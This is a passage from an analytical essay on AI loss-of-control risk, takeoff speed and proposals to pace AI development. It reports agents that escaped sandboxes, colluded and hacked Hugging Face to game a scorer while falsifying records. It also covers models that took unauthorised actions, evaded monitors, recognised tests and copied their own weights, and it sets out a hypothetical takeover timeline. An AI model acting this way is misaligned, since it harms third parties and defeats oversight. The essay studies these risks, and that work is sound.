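One possible safeguard is to allow an AI to help build successors only if they keep certain properties. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers this for a different purpose, as a way for the United States to prove to other countries that its AI won't be used to violate their sovereignty. According to the paper, steering a single system is already difficult, and making the result last across many generations would presumably be harder. If the method worked, people could use it to lock in bad principles. Developers would also give up the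 ability to change an AI's goals, one of their main ways to correct accidents.

Even an honest AI might not be able to prevent the problem. Kokotajlo reports that in several wargames run by the AI Futures Project, AI systems warned company leaders that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The leaders overruled them because they feared rivals would get ahead. This is weak evidence, since players may take risks that real executives wouldn't, but real executives would face the same competitive pressure.

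Developers could undo a poisoned line of models by returning to the last clean version and rebuilding from there. They would need to have kept a copy of that version and to know when the flaw entered. They would also have to give up most of the progress made since. If customers, hospitals or the army already depended on the newer models, many people would argue for keeping them and trying to patch the flaw.

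### Copies beyond recall

A trained model is a set of files, so anyone with the files and enough computing power can run it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down an AI is relatively straightforward if it runs only in data centres, but much harder if it has spread to personal computers. The authorities would have to find the machines first, which might be effectively impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an off switch may not be enough if nobody detects the danger in time, or if people depend too heavily on the system to turn it off.

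In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that AI had shown the ability to resist shutdown only in certain laboratory settings. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to new servers. The report also concluded that AI agents couldn't work independently for long enough to cause a loss of control. That conclusion is weaker now because agents can complete much longer tasks and because OpenAI has since disclosed that some of its agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

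Governments could fight an escaped AI by isolating parts of the network, cutting off its access to computing power and coordinating across borders. However, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that these measures might only delay a determined AI.

An escape could be irreversible without being a catastrophe. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a language model that spreads like a computer virus and survives on so many machines that nobody can ever remove it. People might tolerate it indefinitely, as they do ordinary viruses, if it stayed weak. Fast progress could even help, because if the escaped model couldn't improve itself, defenders would soon have much better AI. This assumes that the defenders' own AI is trustworthy.

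### Seizure of power by a small group

A permanent loss doesn't require misaligned AI. The systems could do exactly what their owners want, and the owners could use them to take power from everyone else.

According to Chan and colleagues, existing checks on power work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A state with a modest lead in military research might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, and its rivals might attack early to prevent that. People with secret access to the best models could also use them to manipulate key officials.

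Dictatorships have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and police who may refuse an order. AI could remove that need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could make AI supporters permanently loyal far more easily than human ones. The regime might also use AI to make commitments that nobody could later revoke. A world government with these tools and no rival states could last an extremely long time.

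This route is easiest to reverse while the group still needs human cooperation, or while others have AI of similar quality. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are currently only about four months behind the best private ones. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate. A lead that now gives a company a commercial advantage could then let it overpower its rivals.

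### Gradual dependence without a takeover

People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without people. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70% of demand. A company has to sell things that people want, and a government that depends on taxpayers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

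If AI does most of the work, these incentives weaken. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. AI profits could put many other states in the same position. With automated police and armies, states would need their citizens' cooperation even less.

People could lose influence to AI without anyone intending it. A company hands decisions to AI because its competitors do, and a government does the same to keep up with other states. People might become richer while their influence shrinks, so the change might not feel like an emergency. In a more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

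Solving the problem in one area can make it worse in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend for their income on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises this account for assuming that society would drift towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The account includes only feedback that reinforces the danger. But people who lose jobs or status organise, and the resulting conflict could slow, redirect or reverse the adoption of AI. Jedlička's historical examples support the general point that technology doesn't determine how societies use it.

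Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture against it. Jedlička is probably right that the process wouldn't be smooth. Whether resistance succeeds may depend on when it comes. Strikes, for example, lose much of their power once AI has replaced the workers. An early backlash could therefore prevent an outcome that a much larger one twenty years later couldn't reverse.

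For this reason, many proposed remedies are meant to preserve human influence while people still have it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because any country that adopts them alone may fall behind. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation to AI isn't permanent as long as people keep the right to decide, have a replacement for the AI, and have institutions that can change the arrangement.

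### What speed does to repair

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay described all its cases as failures of control, in which a system goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. Faster AI progress makes such failures more likely.

Suppose that finding and fixing a fault in an AI takes six months. At today's pace, AI advances by six months in that time. If progress is ten times as fast and the repair still takes six months, AI advances by the equivalent of five years at today's rate. The result depends on how much of the repair AI can speed up:

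| Pace of AI progress | Part of the repair that is also ten times as fast | Time to repair | Progress during the repair, at today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenfold | None | 6 months | 5 years |
| Tenfold | Half | 3.3 months | 2 years and 9 months |
| Tenfold | All | 18 days | 6 months |

Chan and colleagues use a rate of progress at which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. At that rate, training would become about 2.5 times as efficient in six months and, if gains that large are possible, about 10,000 times as efficient in five years. By then, the repair might apply to a model that nobody uses any more, while its successors have inherited the fault or developed new ones.

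Developers could avoid this by pausing until they had finished the repair. A pause works however fast AI is progressing, but a company that pauses loses ground to rivals that continue, and it must first discover the fault to know that it should pause.

Slower progress would help most with oversight, because staff would have time to study each new system, and with seizures of power that depend on a large lead, because rivals would have time to catch up. It would help less with poisoned successors if the flaw was well hidden, because extra time is useful only if people can detect the flaw. An escaped AI could still spread during a slow takeoff, though it would take longer to become dangerous if it relied on improving itself.

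Gradual dependence on AI doesn't require fast progress. A slow takeoff would give people more time to object, but also give institutions more time to reorganise around AI. An established dictatorship also wouldn't need a lead over other countries to make itself permanent. It could replace its police and soldiers with AI over twenty years, using systems that every other government also had.

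## Whether weaker systems give enough warning

Developers can experiment safely only on AI that is too weak to take over, so it matters a lot when faults appear. Optimists think most faults will appear early, while they are still easy to study and fix. Pessimists think an AI may behave well while it is weak but differently once it has real power.

The two sides also disagree about how long AI will stay powerful but still controllable, and so about how much time there will be to learn.

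### Gradual or sudden takeoff

In 2018, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling it in four years requires 19% annual growth. A slow takeoff would therefore include years in which AI was obviously transforming the economy before the most powerful systems arrived.

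Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. Companies try to make AI useful at every stage, so its effects should build up gradually. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Even a slow takeoff could feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines AI that can fully replace human workers and whose output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the totals look like this:

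| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output grows by 98% in the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would raise that to more than a full doubling. Output then doubles again in year 5 alone, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet in year 2, just three years earlier, growth is only 7%, a rate some countries have reached without AI.

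Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the test in 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor, but not that the predecessor's effects will be only slightly weaker. An hour before the first nuclear pile could sustain a chain reaction, it was almost able to but produced hardly any power. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer were not just slightly slower aeroplanes.

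Yudkowsky thinks a similar threshold applies to deception. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing, because people would catch it. Once it is sure it can hide everything, it can act, so a slight rise in ability could change its behaviour from harmless to catastrophic. Economic statistics might give no warning either, because regulation and other delays could keep weaker AI from having much effect. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval and manufacturing take months.

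Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what evolution suggests for AI. Humans have brains much like those of chimpanzees but have had a far greater effect on the world. Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for economic usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI model useful. Yudkowsky answered that the comparison still shows how a small change in design can make a huge range of abilities possible at once.

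Yudkowsky's examples show that smooth technical progress can have sudden effects, but not that it usually does. AI has thousands of uses, each with its own threshold, so its total economic effect could rise smoothly even if every use became practical suddenly. But a takeover might depend on only one or two thresholds. Christiano could therefore be right that AI will change the economy gradually, even if the danger arrives suddenly, as Yudkowsky expects.

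Progress since 2021 fits Christiano's picture of the technology. Companies have released a long series of steadily stronger models, and people have used them profitably well before any could take over. But Yudkowsky had already granted that the technology might improve continuously. He and Christiano disagree about what happens when an AI first becomes able to take over, and nobody has yet built an AI that can.

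World output hasn't settled the question either. If output doubles within 2031, the takeoff will count as "slow" by Christiano's definition only if output has already doubled between January 2027 and December 2030. That would take average growth of 19% a year starting next month. So someone who expects superintelligence by about 2030 will probably predict a "fast" takeoff by this definition, even if they expect AI to improve smoothly throughout.

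Economic output may also be a poor guide to how much time is left. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant argued that an observer could not have noticed unusual economic growth until around 1700, after the point of no return for that transformation had passed.

### Whether three years near human level would help

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, think the outlook would change a great deal if AI stayed near human level for three years before becoming far more capable. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, are much more doubtful.

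In an online argument about this, one of MIRI's critics estimated that such a window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. By then, almost everyone would see that AI was extremely important. Researchers could study misbehaving systems directly, have AI do alignment research, and use it to guard against more dangerous AI. Even the critics considered the risk high, and one put the chance of a takeover at about 35%.

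MIRI's side replied that each of these plans has some chance of working, but they would probably all fail. Nobody can be confident about what the window would look like, so plans for using it are largely guesswork. Yudkowsky compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, its owners have to judge from a small, harmless dragon what a full-grown one will do.

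The critics granted that some risk would always remain, but pointed out that people routinely and successfully apply lessons from one setting to another. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The dragon comparison simply assumes that the two settings are very different.

They also distinguished the level of ability at which AI systems start plotting against people from the level at which such plots could succeed. The comparison treats these as a single threshold.

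- If plotting starts long before AI could succeed, developers can catch clumsy attempts and test ways of preventing them. Individual humans are in this position, since they are clever enough to plot but can't overpower humanity.
- If AI surpasses people at almost everything long before it starts plotting, developers can use it for safety research while it is still trustworthy. One participant guessed that there was about a 60% chance that scheming wouldn't appear until after that point.

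Neither situation helps people much if the two thresholds are close together, and faster progress shortens the time between them. If they are two years apart at today's pace, a tenfold acceleration would reduce that to about ten weeks.

This is a good answer to the claim that gradual progress makes no difference, but developers may not know which situation they are in. An AI that has never considered plotting and an AI that is hiding its plans could behave identically. Training an AI until its attempts disappear might also teach it to conceal them.

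### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. To measure what they could do, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got around these restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

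OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. Agents quickly worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained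 them nothing.

Weaker systems did give a warning, in the sense that developers already knew about this kind of fault. AI systems have exploited badly designed scoring for at least a decade, usually through simple shortcuts.

The scale of the cooperation was much harder to predict. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes expecting to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Instead, agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Together they achieved things that individual agents probably couldn't have. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this, even if the tests had otherwise been realistic.

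Earlier warnings also went unheeded. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed a few days later. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

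OpenAI has since changed a lot:

- It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
- It has isolated its test environments more strictly from the internet and from each other.
- It has started rewarding agents for recognising impossible tasks and stopping safely, and is building training that teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.
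- It paused some training of its latest models. In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The outside investigators couldn't confirm this estimate. They had six days at OpenAI, focused on the week of 7 to 13 July, and didn't examine the company's proposed fixes.

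The incident is good evidence that developers can learn by trial and error. OpenAI found a serious fault in systems that couldn't take over, then built a test for it. When OpenAI ran the model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, its tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. But such a large difference also shows how much behaviour depends on the setting. Someone who had tested only the ChatGPT version could have badly underestimated the danger.

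It also counts against Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would wait to act until it could hide everything, because these agents acted when they couldn't. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of what an agent had done, but these were small tests meant to fool the scorer. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

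Cotra nevertheless fears that this could be the last clear warning. The agents made little effort to deceive human investigators, but later systems might deceive them much more skilfully. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In August, Cotra thought that within six months AI agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company.

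The "halfway" comparison is an impression, with no agreed scale behind it. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication and deception useful. If so, rewarding them for giving up on impossible tasks should help a lot. But this doesn't fully explain why some agents helped the group when doing so didn't benefit their own task.

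Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security wouldn't be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Developers also need agents that behave better and a way to tell whether they do.

### What good behaviour in a test proves

More realistic tests would make it harder for an AI to behave well only while it is being tested, but some differences from real use are hard to remove. For example, no safe test can give an AI the power to disable everyone who might stop it, so testers can't directly observe whether it would misuse that power.

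A dispute over Anthropic's models shows how hard it is to interpret good results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

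A better score could mean that developers learned from a failure and fixed it through better training. It could also mean that the models recognised the test, in which case the fault may still be there and is now harder to find.

An AI can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, and later found one more in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

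This result is reassuring evidence that such incidents have been rare. It is weaker evidence about stronger models, because behaviour that is rare in one generation could become common in the next. Claude also did much of the searching, so the result depends partly on its ability to spot misbehaviour by another version of itself.

### Whether alignment training carries over

Developers don't need their tests to resemble every future situation if good behaviour in one setting reliably carries over to others. Anthropic has some encouraging evidence that it can. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour in a test built around fictional dilemmas. Advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from acting in one, so the models seem to have learned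 something fairly general.

In the same experiments, training a model directly on cases similar to the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved.

In December, Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour in only a narrow set of situations. The two findings are compatible, because some kinds of training can carry over well even if most don't. But both concern models that can't take over, so neither shows whether good behaviour would last if a model became much more powerful.

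### Oversight of stronger models

If training can't guarantee good behaviour, developers have to catch bad behaviour in time. They often use a second AI to monitor an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works.

AI systems are getting harder to monitor. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found in UK AISI's own tests that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved.

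One problem is that models no longer need to write down as much of their reasoning. According to AISI figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers ask them to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

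In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't see their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model, code-named Derwent.

These figures overstate the danger in the experiment as a whole. They leave out runs in which the model refused to try, 64% of all runs with Mythos 5.2. If it refused equally often in the weakest environment, it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. AISI had also turned off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

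But the trend makes experience with weaker models a less reliable guide. OpenAI's plan for preventing another Hugging Face incident depends heavily on reading what its agents write. Monitors that work well on today's agents could miss much more if later agents can plan an attack without writing the plan down.

### When risk is low because AI is weak

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think newer ones are unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment. The report also lists two limitations that bear on this argument: models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, and models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

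METR's reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to safeguards and alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought Anthropic's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't sure its methods would detect a higher risk.

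The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication or removed parts of it but did neither. The reviewers had reason to be cautious about a document they couldn't check independently, and their doubts aren't evidence that the models were misaligned.

Their reason for calling the risk low is still a problem for anyone who hopes to learn gradually. Developers may be able to reuse alignment training that made one model safe, but if a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, they need a new argument for the next one. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, they also have less time to find it.

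## Which event counts as the critical moment and how much time it leaves

How much time developers have to find that argument depends on which event they need it for. People who discuss AI timelines often count down to different events without saying so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six possibilities:

- the development of an AI with particular abilities
- some effect on the physical world
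- the point of no return
- AI taking over AI research, with people effectively out of the loop
- a visible takeover, after which AIs are clearly in charge
- the death of every human being

Two other common candidates are the start of self-sustaining acceleration and the arrival of the first AI with a decisive strategic advantage.

Which event matters depends on what someone wants to do. An economist who wants to know when wages will fall should watch for effects on the physical world, but a regulator who wants people to check AI research has to act before AI takes over that research.

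Many forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when there will be a superhuman AI researcher, roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also forecasts when there will be "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually every task. Neither date shows when people lose control. A company could build a superhuman AI researcher and still have people check everything the AI does, or it could lose control to a group of weaker systems first.

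### The last date when action helps

In his essay on the date of AI takeover, Kokotajlo argues that anyone trying to reduce the danger should plan around the point of no return. Life might be pleasant for years between that point and a takeover, but nobody could use those years to prevent it.

People may lose control so gradually that no single day stands out. Mowshowitz expects something like this, but still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return. Similarly, a swimmer drifting towards a waterfall feels the current strengthen little by little, but at some distance from the edge can no longer reach the bank. A faster swimmer could turn back later, so that distance depends on the swimmer as well as the river.

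Suppose the chance that governments could still halt dangerous AI development is 80% in 2028, 50% in 2029, 20% in 2030 and 5% in 2031. Nothing dramatic happens in any of these years. But a government that thinks a 5% chance is too small to justify trying has to act by 2030.

Each remedy also has its own deadline. Developers can delete a model until somebody copies it beyond their reach, and governments can close data centres until their hospitals and armies can't function without them. The point of no return for everyone comes when the last workable remedy fails, but a group with only one remedy may run out of time much earlier.

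### One future with five critical dates

Suppose an AI company's systems take over its research in December 2028. People still set the goals but no longer follow most of the work. A year later, the company stops hiring and buying chips, but progress keeps speeding up.

The systems are secretly misaligned. By December 2030, they have rewritten the software that data centres around the world use to monitor AI and shut it down. They couldn't yet win a fight against humanity, but nobody knows there is a reason to fight them, and nobody will find out in time. In December 2031, their successors become able to take control, but they wait until robots can run the power stations and chip factories, and take over openly in December 2033.

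| Event | Date | Time from December 2026 | What people can do just afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | December 2028 | 2 years | Pause the research and study the systems |
| Self-sustaining acceleration begins | December 2029 | 3 years | Still pause, though freezing staff and chips no longer stops the acceleration |
| Point of no return | December 2030 | 4 years | Nothing that works |
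| First system with a decisive advantage | December 2031 | 5 years | Nothing that works |
| Visible takeover | December 2033 | 7 years | Nothing that works |

Two forecasters could agree on every detail of this story, yet one could say the critical moment is two years away and the other seven.

Now suppose that governments start a five-year programme today to build monitoring equipment that AI can't tamper with. They finish in December 2031, which is two years before anyone sees a takeover but still a year too late.

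The events could also come in a different order. In Kokotajlo's example of weak AI spreading through the economy, people might lose the political ability to change course before AI automates AI research. If the systems in this story had been well aligned, they could have taken over the research and accelerated it without people losing control.

### When preparation has to begin

The latest time to start preparing is simple to calculate if the critical date is known:

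latest start = critical date − time that preparation takes

In the story above, a three-year programme would have to start by December 2027 to finish before the point of no return.

Nobody knows the critical date, so planners need the whole range of possible dates, not just one year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the critical date comes within the next two years. A three-year plan that starts today then has at least a 20% chance of failing. That minimum holds whether the forecaster's median is 2031 or 2050, though an early median could mean more risk in the third year.

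People who plan around the median estimate for the critical moment accept more risk than they may realise. If that median is December 2035, a plan that finishes just before then has an almost 50% chance of being too late.

Mowshowitz also warns against planning only for short timelines. A good plan has to work if an intelligence explosion happens in 2027 and also if it takes longer to arrive. A company that abandoned all its five-year safety projects for quick fixes might badly need those projects in 2032. Developers could allow for both possibilities by starting a long project now and keeping a cruder fallback that could be ready within months.

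Another option is to do the slow parts of the preparation before anyone knows whether they will be necessary. Chan and colleagues argue that normal policymaking would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, so governments should prepare in advance and activate their measures as evidence emerges. Olson (2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*) quotes their warning that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". For example, suppose it takes two years to pass a law allowing a government to pause AI training, and one month to use it. A government that waits for a clear warning before it starts will need 25 months from the warning, while one that has already passed the law will need one month.

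Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls creating the option to slow down "building the brakes". Someone can support having that option without believing it is time to use it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Stopping development also takes time. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a popular proposal under which a company must convince outside auditors that each model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it can't. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Even a driver who can see exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes take longer to work than expected.

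If an AI company stopped only at the last moment, there would be little time to negotiate with other countries. Someone might also steal a nearly dangerous model, or the methods for building it, while the company was still following the rules. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve the model.

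### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Early preparation is usually easy to abandon if it turns out to be unnecessary, but taking an irreversible step early means giving up the chance to learn first whether it is a mistake.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this problem in 1974, using the example of whether to develop natural land that nobody could restore afterwards. Someone who leaves the land alone can still develop it later. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping this choice open makes waiting valuable if more information is on the way, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

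Suppose a company has built an AI that it could put in charge of its research, and that it couldn't undo this. There is a 90% chance that the result is good, worth +100, and a 10% chance of disaster, worth −1,000. If the company goes ahead now, the average result is:

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −10

Now suppose that the company can wait at a cost of 5, and that by the end of the wait it will know for certain whether the result would be a disaster. If so, it cancels the project and gets nothing. Otherwise it goes ahead:

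0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 5 = 85

Waiting turns a project that isn't worth doing into a very good one. But if the bad result is worth only −20, going ahead averages 88 and waiting still averages 85, so the company should go ahead. With these odds, waiting is better only if the possible loss is more than 50.

This is why someone can reasonably want AI companies to release ordinary products quickly but be very slow about letting AI design its own successors. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, people can repair the loss. The argument for waiting applies to irreversible steps that could cause enormous losses.

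The wait also has to teach the company something. Suppose it reveals a coming disaster only some of the time, and the company goes ahead whenever it finds nothing:

| Chance that waiting reveals a coming disaster | Average result of waiting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85 |
| 50% | 35 |
| 15% | 0 |

If the chance is below 15%, the company would do better to cancel the project immediately than to wait. This is a serious problem if AI systems can recognise tests and hide their faults, because months of testing might reveal very little. Extra time is worth much more if researchers use it to develop better ways to find such faults.

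Waiting also becomes less attractive if a rival might go ahead in the meantime. Suppose that whoever goes first settles the outcome for everyone, and the rival won't wait to learn anything. If the rival's AI has the same 10% chance of disaster, waiting is still better than going ahead now as long as the rival is less than 95% likely to go first. If the rival's AI has a 30% chance of disaster, that threshold drops from 95% to about 30%.

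A company can therefore justify racing if it believes its rivals are both fast and much more reckless than it is. Companies have an incentive to believe this, and their rivals may believe the same about them.

### Amodei's pacing proposals

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, without stopping, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

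*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation in November. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. It would also include measures to control the pace of AI progress, such as a "speed limit" on the feedback loop. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

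The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without human intervention or understanding. Companies have used AI for years to make small improvements to their own systems, so a ban on all AI assistance would be hard to define. A waiting period avoids that problem because it depends on how new the model is, not on what kind of help it gives.

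Anthropic has also taken two voluntary steps:

- It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. Amodei describes this as an experiment, and said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).
- It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its weights from theft. Amodei says that no incident prompted this.

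A legal waiting period would need a clear starting point. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers give an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model. Until the wait ended, they could continue training that version but otherwise use it only for safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and increase to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear only when many agents work together, take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version, for example to fight an AI that was already causing damage.

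This version is stricter than Amodei's, since it blocks nearly all internal use, not just capabilities research. But it lets developers train the next version during the wait, because annawang worries that forbidding this would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing.

### How much time the proposals would gain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, has used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these measures. Lifland (2026) gives results for the waiting periods and for Anthropic's training delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of a stronger measure, which would let a company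 use at most 15% of its compute to improve capabilities.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
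| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% limit on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

Only the limit on compute reaches even the lower end of the one or two years that Amodei hoped for.

The waiting periods gain so little time because research continues during them. Gould and Bostock explain that the company keeps using the best model it is already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Waiting periods might have a larger effect as progress speeds up, because more progress happens during a fixed wait. If AI were improving ten times as fast as today, a company observing a 60-day wait would do its research with models that lag its newest by about 20 months of progress at today's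 pace.

The training delay gains even less time because it happens once and affects only one kind of work. Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments in the meantime, so the delayed run can start with better methods than it would have had in November. Lifland's median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

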